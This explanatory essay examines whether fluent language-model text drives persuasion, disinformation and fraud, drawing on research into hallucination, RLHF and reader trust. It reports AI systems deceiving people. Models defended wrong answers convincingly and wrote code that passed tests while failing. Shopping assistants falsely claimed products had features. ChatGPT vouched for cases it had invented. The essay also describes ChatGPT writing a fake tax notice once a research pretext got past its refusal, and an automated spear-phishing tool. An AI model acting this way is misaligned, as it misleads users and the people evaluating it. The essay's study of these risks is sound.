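# How Language Models Enable Persuasion, Disinformation and Fraud, and Whether Fluent Text Is the Main Risk

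## What is the argument that fluent text is the main danger?

Language models are computer programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of a passage. A program that predicts well enough can continue almost any opening in almost any style, such as that of a school essay, a tax demand or a letter of condolence. Since November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, a language model set up for conversation, researchers and governments have worried that people will use such programs to spread propaganda, commit fraud and persuade others of falsehoods. One view is that the main danger comes from the writing itself, because it is fluent and plausible, can support whichever side the user chooses, and costs almost nothing to produce. Critics reply that persuasive writing was never scarce and that any danger lies elsewhere.

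*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this worry, in which GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, argued both for and against a conspiracy theory to the same person. The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and this participant chose the idea that the government spreads "chemtrails", chemicals that aircraft supposedly release, to control behaviour. The participant's confidence in the theory began at 49 on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose to 99 after GPT-4o, on the researchers' instructions, argued for the theory with invented evidence. In a second conversation, GPT-4o rebutted the false claims, explaining among other things that the trails are contrails, ordinary condensation behind aircraft engines, and the participant's confidence fell to 10.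 This is only one person, whom the researchers chose as an illustration.

Swindlers can use language models too. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool for phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into clicking a link or giving up private information. The tool ran mainly on GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o searched the web for each target and wrote a profile, which the tool used to write a personal email. For *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, Reuters reporters got ChatGPT to write a fake "Final Notice" from the US tax authority that demanded $2,473.65 within 48 hours and threatened to take the money from the recipient's wages. ChatGPT had refused until the reporters said the request was for research.

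Refusals of that kind come from post-training, the training a company gives a model after it has learned to predict text. Post-training often rewards answers that people or other models rate highly, and it teaches the model to answer questions politely and decline some requests. Developers can also use it to make a model more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to predict how much a reply would shift a listener's opinion. At each turn of the conversation, they generated at least twelve possible replies from the chatbot and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

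### Persuasion, manipulation, propaganda, disinformation and fraud

People use these five words loosely, and the argument about fluent text may hold for some of them and fail for others.

Persuasion is changing someone's mind by giving reasons that the person can inspect and reject, as Simon (2026) uses the word in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fitness coach who explains the proven health benefits of exercise. It calls this "rational persuasion" because it uses "persuasion" alone to include manipulation. Good reasons can still lead to harm. In another of the paper's examples, someone accepts sound advice to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

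If the coach also shames the client about their body, that is manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. It distinguishes this from coercion, which forcibly narrows a person's choices. Philosophers have not settled on a definition. One popular proposal is that manipulation is hidden influence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that this would exclude guilt trips, which are obvious to the person being manipulated.

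El-Sayed and colleagues concede that persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, because people mix the two, as the coach does. In written argument, manipulation can also look like persuasion. The chemtrails conversation presented claims, evidence and a conclusion, but it was manipulation, of the kind called deception, because the evidence did not exist. The participant could have discovered that only by checking.

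*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines propaganda as a deliberate attempt to shape perceptions and direct behaviour to further an actor's interest. Propaganda can be true, as when a government pays for a hundred articles that give accurate figures on a rival country's crime rate. An influence operation is an organised and usually covert effort of this sort, such as those that US intelligence agencies say Russia and Iran aimed at American presidential elections.

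The European Commission's *Online disinformation* defines disinformation as false or misleading content spread to deceive or for economic or political gain, and misinformation as the same content spread without harmful intent. In Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous* (December 2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described a researcher who had asked ChatGPT to write about vaccines "in the style of disinformation". ChatGPT invented a study, which it attributed to a leading medical journal, finding that the COVID-19 vaccine worked in about 2 people out of 100. That text would be disinformation if someone posted it to frighten people off vaccination, but misinformation if a worried parent passed it on.

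Under the United Kingdom's *Fraud Act 2006*, a person can commit fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, intending to gain by it or to expose someone else to a loss. Nobody has to fall for it, so a criminal who sent out the fake tax notice would meet the definition even if every recipient deleted it.

### The argument in four premises

Two more terms come first. Fluency is how well formed and easy to read a text is, whatever its truth. Plausibility is how likely a claim seems to a reader who has not checked it. The argument then runs:

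1. Readers take fluent, plausible text as a sign that the writer knows the subject and is acting in good faith.
2. Language models produce such text whether or not it is true.
3. They do so at almost no marginal cost, that is, the cost of one more message or one more conversation.
4. The cost of writing such text by hand used to limit persuasion, propaganda and fraud.

The conclusion is that persuasion, propaganda and fraud will all grow.

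The claim about readers rests on the economic idea of signalling, which holds that a sign is worth trusting when it takes effort to fake. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) gives the example of a handwritten apology, which is more convincing than a text message because it takes more time and effort. A well-written letter on a technical subject used to work in a similar way, since the writer had to know the material and care enough to spend time on it. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) applies the idea to freelancers bidding for jobs. Employers could learn something about a freelancer's effort from a written proposal as long as proposals took effort to write. The argument's obvious weakness is that readers should stop trusting the sign once anyone can produce it effortlessly. It therefore holds only if readers are slow to adjust, or if they find fluent writing convincing even when they know how easy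 it is to produce.

A model that writes without regard to truth may state a falsehood by accident, because it learned to produce likely text, or because someone told it to. Marcus made a stronger claim in the Scientific American article, that such systems have no way to reason or to check what they produce. That is no longer true of later models, but the argument does not depend on it. GPT-4o could rebut the chemtrails theory, and it argued for the theory because the researchers asked it to. A better-informed model might write a better falsehood. The problem also remains when the model is right, because a reader may accept a correct answer because it reads well, without judging it. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the word "epistemia" for the condition in which plausible language takes the place of evaluating a claim, and insists that this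 does not depend on error rates.

*Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3, a model from 2020, took about two seconds and less than one cent to write an email in which a law firm's IT department asks an associate to reset a password. For comparison, Marcus put the spending of Russian "troll farms", offices of people paid to post under false names, at more than a million dollars a month during the 2016 US election. Language models have lowered the cost of composing text. Printing made copies cheap centuries ago, and email made them nearly free, but writing distinct messages and answering people who wrote back remained expensive. Goldstein and colleagues note that investigators often uncover influence operations because the same pasted text appears repeatedly. A model can word each message differently and continue the conversation when someone replies.

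The argument depends most on the premise that the cost of writing used to be the limit, and people have disputed that premise from the start. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes a discussion of GPT-3 in which one view was that human labour might remain the cheaper way to produce disinformation. Others thought automation was far cheaper, and the participants agreed that the question needed research. Two years later, Goldstein and colleagues made a detailed case for the premise. They argued that as propaganda gets cheaper, more actors will find it worth trying, campaigns will get bigger, and tactics that were once too expensive, such as writing for each reader separately, will become affordable.

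Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, reject the premise for misinformation. They argue that false stories were already easy to produce and that many sit online unnoticed, so the main limit is getting people to see them. This objection applies more strongly to propaganda than to fraud, because a propagandist needs an audience, while a swindler needs only an address and one person who believes the email. "All three will grow" is therefore three predictions, each of which needs its own evidence.

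### What else could be the main risk

Even if persuasion, propaganda and fraud all grow, it does not follow that fluent text is the *main* danger. That is a comparison, and it needs something to compare with. A fair test is to imagine taking away one factor while leaving the rest in place, and to ask which removal would prevent the most harm. The rival candidates are these:

- Reach, or how many people see or hear a message: Simon thinks winning someone's attention is harder than being persuasive.
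- Demand for false beliefs: Williams (2025), in *The marketplace of rationalizations*, describes markets in which people compete to supply reasons for what others already want to believe.
- Personal targeting, or fitting a message to what the sender knows about the recipient's opinions, work or fears.
- Cloned voices and faces, which borrow the trust that people place in someone they recognise.
- Autonomous agents, programs that carry out many steps with little supervision: the phishing tool that Heiding and colleagues built also finds the target, sends the email and records the click.

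These are not fully separate from fluent text. An agent that runs a phishing campaign still has to write the email, and a person or machine still has to write a message tailored to one recipient. Reach and demand are more clearly separate, because both existed in full before any machine could write.

### How to read a persuasive effect

Much of the evidence comes from experiments that report a persuasive effect in percentage points. In the design that Hackenburg and colleagues used, people rate their agreement with a political statement on a 0 to 100 scale. Some then talk to a chatbot that argues for a set position, while a control group has no persuasive conversation. Everyone rates the statement again, and

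persuasive effect = average final rating of those who had the conversation − average final rating of the control group.

Suppose the first group ends at an average of 58 and the control group at 50. The effect is 8 percentage points. That average could result from everyone moving by 8 points, or from one person in five moving by 40 while the rest didn't move, so it doesn't mean that 8 people in 100 changed their minds. Simon compares a shift of about ten points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talking to the barman and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

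Percentages and percentage points are easy to confuse. If one chatbot has an effect of 8 percentage points and another has an effect of 10, the gap is 2 points, but it is also correct to call the second 25% more persuasive, which sounds like a much bigger difference.

The comparison group matters as well. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, the control group read one-sided information cards, so the measured effect is what the chatbot adds to reading. Costello and colleagues had no group without a persuasive conversation and compared each person's belief before and after. Figures from these designs cannot be compared directly. None of them separates the effect of good reasons from the effect of tricks. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because it counts any change of belief or behaviour, however the chatbot caused it. An opinion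 recorded straight after a conversation may also fade, so Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in one of their experiments again a month later.

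## Why can a language model sound right without being right?

The second premise of the argument is that language models write fluent, plausible text whether or not it is true. This is largely because of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model to give the token that actually came next a higher probability in future, without checking whether the sentence is true.

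Suppose a sentence begins with a person's name followed by "was born in the month of". The table gives invented but realistic probabilities for the next word for Albert Einstein, whose birthday appears in many texts, and for Nora Velling, an imaginary person with one short obituary.

| Next word | Einstein | Velling |
|---|---|---|
| March | 97% | 9% |
| August | 1% | 9% |
| One of the other ten months | 1% | 81% |
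| Anything else | 1% | 1% |

In both cases, the program gives a 99% probability that the next word is a month, because countless sentences show what sort of word belongs there. But it has little information about which month is right for Velling. A chatbot's software typically draws a word according to the probabilities, adds it and moves on to the next. The sentence about Velling will therefore read as well as the one about Einstein, but the month will be wrong about nine times in ten. The same thing happens with larger patterns, such as legal citations. Every court filing in the training text shows what a citation looks like, but any particular case may appear only once or twice.

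For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all in the requested day-month format, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all plausible but wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods "hallucinations".

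One might blame errors in the training text, and models do repeat those. But Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already argued that a model that predicts text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions. The later paper extends the proof by comparing two tasks. One is to write true statements. The other is to sort a pile of statements, half of them true and half false, into the right heaps. Writing turns out to be the harder task, and roughly

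share of written statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly.

The exact bound subtracts two terms from the right-hand side. One is the number of acceptable answers divided by the number of false ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. The other measures how far the model's probabilities are from real frequencies, and pretraining tends to keep it small. If nothing in the training text separates true birthdays from false ones, sorting them is no better than tossing a coin, and half will be sorted wrongly. The bound then implies that nearly every birthday the model writes will be false.

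Kalai and colleagues tie the error rate on facts like these, which follow no pattern, to the share that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. If many of the butterflies in a net belong to species caught only once, there are probably many species that nobody has caught yet.

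This does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does one that answers only from a fixed list of correct answers and otherwise declines. The proof concerns models trained to match the whole range of human writing. Developers use post-training partly to remove false statements, so the proof doesn't by itself explain why they survive.

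### Why tests reward guessing

Part of the answer that Kalai and colleagues give is the way developers grade their models. They compare them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model's best guess has a probability p of being right. Then

expected score for guessing = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

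while the score for admitting ignorance is 0. Guessing wins whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random, where p is 1/365. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits what it doesn't know. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded answers simply as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit.

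Their remedy is one that some school exams already use, which is to take points off for wrong answers. Each question would state a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering and should decline. At 95% sure it would expect half a point and should answer.

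They want this scoring in the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore when the best-known rankings still reward guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, has moved slightly in that direction by giving not hallucinating 5% of the weight in the October version of its main index. It gives twice as much weight to accuracy on the same questions, and accuracy still rewards a lucky guess.

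### Training on approval

Exam scores are not the only thing developers train for. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the model to write answers that the second program rates highly. Raters often can't tell whether an answer is correct, so they reward answers that look correct. (They also tend to like answers that agree with them.)

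*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects the raters. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students could run a program and had ten minutes to judge whether it worked. The researchers paid more for correct judgements and didn't reveal whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

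| Task and source of the reward | Rise in answers approved (points) | Wrong answers approved, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the share of correct answers barely changed, but the model defended its wrong answers better. Before RLHF, it might begin by arguing for answer A and end up arguing for B, or invent evidence that had nothing to do with the question. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented statistics were convincing. Its incorrect programs became harder to read, and some of them passed every test the students wrote. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer than before on the programs, so they were not putting in less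 effort.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they used small models, with about 7 billion adjustable numbers each. The programming reward was also only a stand-in for human ratings, based on the simple checks that students tended to run. But when Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead of seeming correct, the models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. This makes the result more persuasive, because it suggests that the problem was the reward and not reinforcement learning itself. Hackenburg and colleagues later found, similarly, that tuning chatbots to persuade made them less accurate.

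### Is it "bullshit"?

Some philosophers think "hallucination" is the wrong word, because it suggests a mind that normally sees the world correctly. In a 2024 article, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech produced with indifference to the truth. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it, a bullshitter may say true things without caring whether they are true. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt says the bullshitter hides "his enterprise", meaning what he is really up to. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that language models cannot be concerned with truth, and that their designers built them to produce text that merely looks like an attempt at it. They distinguish "soft" bullshit, which is only indifference to the truth, from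 "hard" bullshit, which also aims to mislead the audience about the speaker's purpose.

A model's probabilities do carry some information about what is true. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's answers and its internal activity both help to predict whether it is right. They also reprint an OpenAI chart showing that, after pretraining, the probabilities GPT-4 (2023) gave to answers on multiple-choice questions closely matched its success rate. The three different birthdays a model gave for Kalai also suggest that it had not learned the date, since it would probably have repeated a date it had learned.

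For *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues turned the dispute into a measurement. They take a model's "belief" in a statement to be the probability, p, that it assigns to the statement being true when they put it as a multiple-choice question. They then record whether the model claims in conversation that the statement is true (y = 1) or false (y = 0), and calculate

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|.

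The index is near 0 when a model's claims depend closely on its beliefs and near 1 when they depend little on them. A liar who always claims the opposite of what he believes also scores 0, which fits Frankfurt's account because such a liar is not indifferent to the truth. An honest mistake also keeps the index low, because the model claims what it "believes".

Liang and colleagues applied this index to shopping assistants built on small models and trained with RLHF to please customers immediately. Each customer wanted a certain feature, and the researchers controlled what the assistant could see about the cheapest product. When the product information didn't mention the feature, one model claimed 20.9% of the time before RLHF that the product had it, and 84.5% of the time afterwards. When the information showed that the feature was missing or not what the customer wanted, the figure rose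 from 11.8% to 67.9%. The index rose by 0.285. The researchers conclude that RLHF had done less to confuse the model about the truth than to stop it from reporting the truth.

This fits the word "bullshit" quite well, but it undermines the claim that models are incapable of anything else. The same model tracked the truth much better before it was trained with the developers' reward, so indifference to truth comes in degrees and depends partly on training. The exact figures warrant caution because a multiple-choice probability is a crude measure of belief, another language model classified the assistants' claims, and the training rewarded customer satisfaction more exclusively than a company would probably risk.

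### Reasons written after the answer

People who doubt an answer often ask the chatbot to explain it. Sarkar (2024) points out in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that the explanation is just more predicted text. When asked why it gave an answer, the model writes text that plausibly follows from the question, the answer and the request for a reason. It does not consult a record of the calculations behind the answer, so the reason it gives may have played no part in producing that answer.

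His example is a pair of New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real. It replied that they were and that they could be found in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. ChatGPT generated this answer by the same process as the invented cases, so the answer was no better as evidence.

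Sarkar's argument works less well for reasoning that comes before the answer, because a model can use what it has already written. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and reliably found one. Writing out the reasoning helps when each step can expose a mistake, as in counting, but it may not make a model more candid. When Liang and colleagues told several models to reason before giving advice, the advice contained more empty rhetoric and more "paltering", which means saying something true in order to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks.

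### How often do models guess now?

The best recent figures come from a test of factual knowledge that Artificial Analysis runs. For Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate leaves out the questions that a model gets right. If a model answers 70 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 18 wrong and declines 12, its rate is 18/30, or 60%, although only 18% of its replies were wrong. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't have the right one.

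By that measure, the leading models of autumn 2026 differ widely. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon (the latter on a medium reasoning setting), have the lowest rates Artificial Analysis lists, at 4% each.

A developer can also lower this rate without making a model less accurate. On an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones. A year later, on a harder set of questions, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% correctly and about 12%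 wrongly. It still gave a wrong answer, rather than none, to more than half of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, but there were far fewer of those questions.

Other measures give very different numbers. OpenAI first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, then changed the figure to 2% within hours (Fortune, 2026). A low rate isn't evidence of knowledge either, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. The test also counts only the falsehoods a model produces when asked for a correct answer, so it would have missed the chemtrail evidence that GPT-4o invented on researchers' instructions.

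## Why do readers trust fluent text?

The first premise of the argument is that readers trust fluent, plausible text. This might be because ease of reading itself makes text feel true, or because readers have learned from experience that good writing usually comes from careful, honest people. Readers can unlearn the habit of trusting good writing when it stops being a reliable sign of care and honesty, but the feeling of truth may persist even in those who know its cause.

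### When easy reading feels like truth

Psychologists call the ease with which someone takes in information "processing fluency". It is an experience in the reader rather than a property of the text, although well-formed text tends to produce it. In *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Unkelbach (2010) list repetition, familiar structure and strong visual contrast among its causes. Coherent arguments are also easier to follow than incoherent ones (*Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*). The theory is that people notice the ease but not its cause, and take the ease as a sign that the statement is true.

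In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether legibility alone could make statements seem true. They asked 229 undergraduates to judge 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half of them about obscure cities so that most students would have to guess. The statements appeared on a white screen in colours that were either easy to read (blue and red) or harder to read (green, yellow and light blue). Students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy ones significantly more often.

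Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, put the effect at d = 0.13, which is tiny (by convention, 0.2 counts as small). Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. Silva and colleagues also list other experiments that used colour contrast or graphic style to make statements easier or harder to read. Those effects ran from 0.12 to 1.65, a suspiciously wide range. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, found no effect on judged truth in two online studies, even though participants read the high-contrast statements faster. After pooling their results with the published ones, they doubt that the effect is robust.

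The evidence on repetition is much better. Reber and Unkelbach describe a classic 1977 experiment in which people heard forty statements and rated each from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). Some were true, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and others were false, such as the claim that the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947. In a later session, people heard twenty of the statements again, mixed with twenty new ones, and rated the repeated ones as more likely to be true, which is known as the illusory truth effect.

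In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, and after correcting for this they estimated the average effect at 0.37 on a scale much like Cohen's d. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement picked at random would be rated truer than a new one about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. For news headlines, the effect was only 0.17.

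The effect also fades with time. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) followed 567 people and found that repeated statements scored 0.68 points higher than new ones on the seven-point scale immediately after the first reading, but only 0.39 points after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. More repetition can offset some of this decline, since *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) found that belief kept rising with up to 27 repetitions.

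In the few experiments that reworded the statement, Ye and colleagues found that the effect of repetition was at least as large as with identical wording. A propagandist who has a model rephrase the same claim a hundred times would therefore probably lose none of the effect. But the effect shrank to 0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when people had to judge whether a statement was true the first time they saw it. Repetition seems to work mainly on people who don't ask themselves whether a statement is true as they read it.

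These experiments varied text colour or the number of times people encountered a sentence. None compared good prose with bad, so they support the premise only by analogy. The experiment by Wen and colleagues comes closer, because evaluators approved more wrong answers after the model had learned to argue consistently. But training had changed the content of the arguments as well as how easy they were to follow.

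### Good writing as evidence about the writer

While good writing still took a lot of effort to produce, readers had a sensible reason, and not just a feeling, to treat it as a sign that a text could be trusted.

Suppose that someone receives 100 genuine messages and 100 fraudulent ones, and that 90 of the genuine messages and 10 of the fraudulent ones are polished. Then

probability that a polished message is genuine = 90 ÷ (90 + 10) = 90%.

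Now suppose scammers start using language models, and 90 of the fraudulent messages are polished too. The probability becomes 90 ÷ (90 + 90), or 50%.

| | Polished and genuine | Polished and fraudulent | Chance that a polished message is genuine | Chance that a clumsy message is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90 | 10 | 90% | 10% |
| After | 90 | 90 | 50% | 50% |

Polish no longer helps readers distinguish genuine messages from fraudulent ones. A reader with the old habit still believes that a polished message has a 90% chance of being genuine, and so trusts 90 fraudulent messages instead of 10. The reader also still dismisses clumsy messages, although half of them are now honest. This can happen even if no message is more convincing than good letters already were.

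Reber and Unkelbach similarly argue that it is reasonable to treat processing fluency, the ease with which a person processes a statement, as a sign of truth if most of the statements that person meets are true. In their example, people judge 60% of familiar statements to be true, and 90% of familiar statements are true. People are then right 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time, which is better than guessing. If only 20% of the statements were true, the same habit would make them right 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

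Employers hiring freelance programmers lost a useful written signal when language models became common. *Making Talk Cheap*, by Galdin and Silbert, examines job proposals on Freelancer.com, where bids in the sample ran from $30 to $250. Before then, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it predicted that the worker would complete the job. After models spread, tailoring no longer predicted this, and employers became much less willing to accept a higher bid for a tailored proposal. In a simulation of the older market without the written signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

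Employers also adjusted quickly. In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave some paying members a tool that wrote a tailored cover letter with one click, and employers could not see who had used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) examined more than five million letters in *Signaling in the Age of AI*. They found that the correlation between tailoring and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, while the correlation between replies and workers' reputation scores on the site rose by 22%. The drop for tailoring began in the first month and was larger among employers who had hired recently. Cui and colleagues point out that relying on reputation may favour established workers over newcomers.

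This is a problem for the premise, which assumes that readers are slow to learn. But a typical job in that study drew about fifty bids, and an employer soon learns whether the person they hired can do the work. Someone who hears from the tax authority once a year doesn't get that kind of practice. Laboratory experiments also suggest that practice matters. Silva and colleagues describe studies in which people learned to treat ease of reading as a sign of *falsehood* when a computer told them whether each of dozens of judgements was correct. In their own experiments, people's trust in repeated statements was harder to reverse than their trust in legible ones.

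Polished writing can even be a bad sign. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million scientific papers posted online before peer review. More complex writing went with a higher chance of later publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers with no sign of a model's help, but with a lower chance among papers that a model had probably helped to write. The method for detecting a model's help is imperfect, and publication is only a rough measure of quality. Still, the result suggests that elaborate prose did not fool the expert reviewers, who read more closely than most people do.

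### Can readers tell when a machine wrote it?

Readers could still use fluency as a signal if they could tell which texts a model wrote. In 2023, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman reported that people could not do this with short self-descriptions. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes their accuracy as 50 to 52% across six experiments with 4,600 participants, which is about what guessing would achieve.

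Newer research has mostly agreed, with some exceptions. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) asked people to rate how likely news texts were to be machine-written and found almost no difference between the scores for human and machine-written texts. Their accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts, but after about 30 it declined and they increasingly called everything fake. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviewed 30 studies of AI-generated content, 17 of which reported no confidence that people do better than chance at identifying it. However, one study in the review found 85% accuracy among people who knew their conversation partner might be a chatbot, compared with 52% among people who had no warning.

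Experience helps even more than a warning. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) tested five people who regularly wrote with language models. *Beyond Detection* (2026) reports that their majority vote misjudged the origin of only 1 of 300 non-fiction articles, and that paraphrasing the machine's text did not mislead them. They looked for predictable sentences, flawless grammar and tidy, optimistic endings. Those were habits of models from 2024, and later models may not share them.

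Most readers use unreliable cues to judge whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) often took typos, emotional language and even poor reasoning as signs of a human author, and some took well-organised, confident prose as a sign of a machine. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) found that similar cues, such as emotion in advice about diabetes, misled people. Anyone can ask a model to add a typo or a personal touch. Some people make the opposite mistake and expect machines to write badly. Among participants in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) who got no feedback, those who believed that AI writes grammatically were better at telling AI text from human text than those who didn't.

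Even perfect detection of machine-written text would only partly restore fluency's value as a signal, because honest people use language models too. A reader who knows that a machine wrote a letter from a bank still doesn't know whether the bank sent it. People can also judge whether a text is true without knowing who or what wrote it. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants recognised machine authorship in 44.6% of truthful machine-written items and 58.6% of fake ones, but correctly judged whether the content was legitimate or fake in 65.8% and 75.1% of cases, respectively. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) concludes that teaching people to spot AI text may not be enough unless they also learn to evaluate its claims.

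### The case that readers are not gullible

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber would say that we underestimate readers if we assume they trust fluent text. Sperber, Mercier and several colleagues use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the checks people apply to what others tell them. People compare a claim with what they already believe, consider whether the speaker is competent and means well, and look for flaws in any argument. The reasoning is partly evolutionary. If listeners had believed everything, speakers would have exploited them until listening was no longer worthwhile. Mercier thinks people err more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information.

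Some of the evidence on repetition fits this view. Ye and colleagues note that repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable. They also found that when people had some indication that a statement was false, such as an unreliable source or a later correction, repeated statements on average seemed less true than new ones. But in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, repetition raised belief even in statements that participants knew enough to reject. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims* found the same among people who accept climate science. These findings can be consistent with vigilance, since people may rate a statement as slightly more true without being convinced of it.

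Unfamiliar facts are a harder test of vigilance. A message might claim that a hospital abroad recorded 212 cases of a rare side effect last March. Most readers have no belief that contradicts this, and the number isn't absurd. Any argument the message builds on that number may also be valid, so readers can check only the source. Vigilant readers would be expected to hesitate if the source is a stranger, however good the prose, and to accept the number if they trust the source.

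People can have good reasons to trust a chatbot. Someone who has seen it answer questions about recipes and spreadsheets correctly has evidence that it is competent, but that evidence may not apply to obscure medical statistics, or to a chatbot instructed to persuade. This may help explain why people in persuasive chats could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, Williams says that people can reason well and still form false beliefs because they trusted the wrong source or saw only selected evidence. He also doubts that falsehoods have reliable surface features, giving the example of "enhanced interrogation", a calm phrase for torture that misleads more than an emotional one would.

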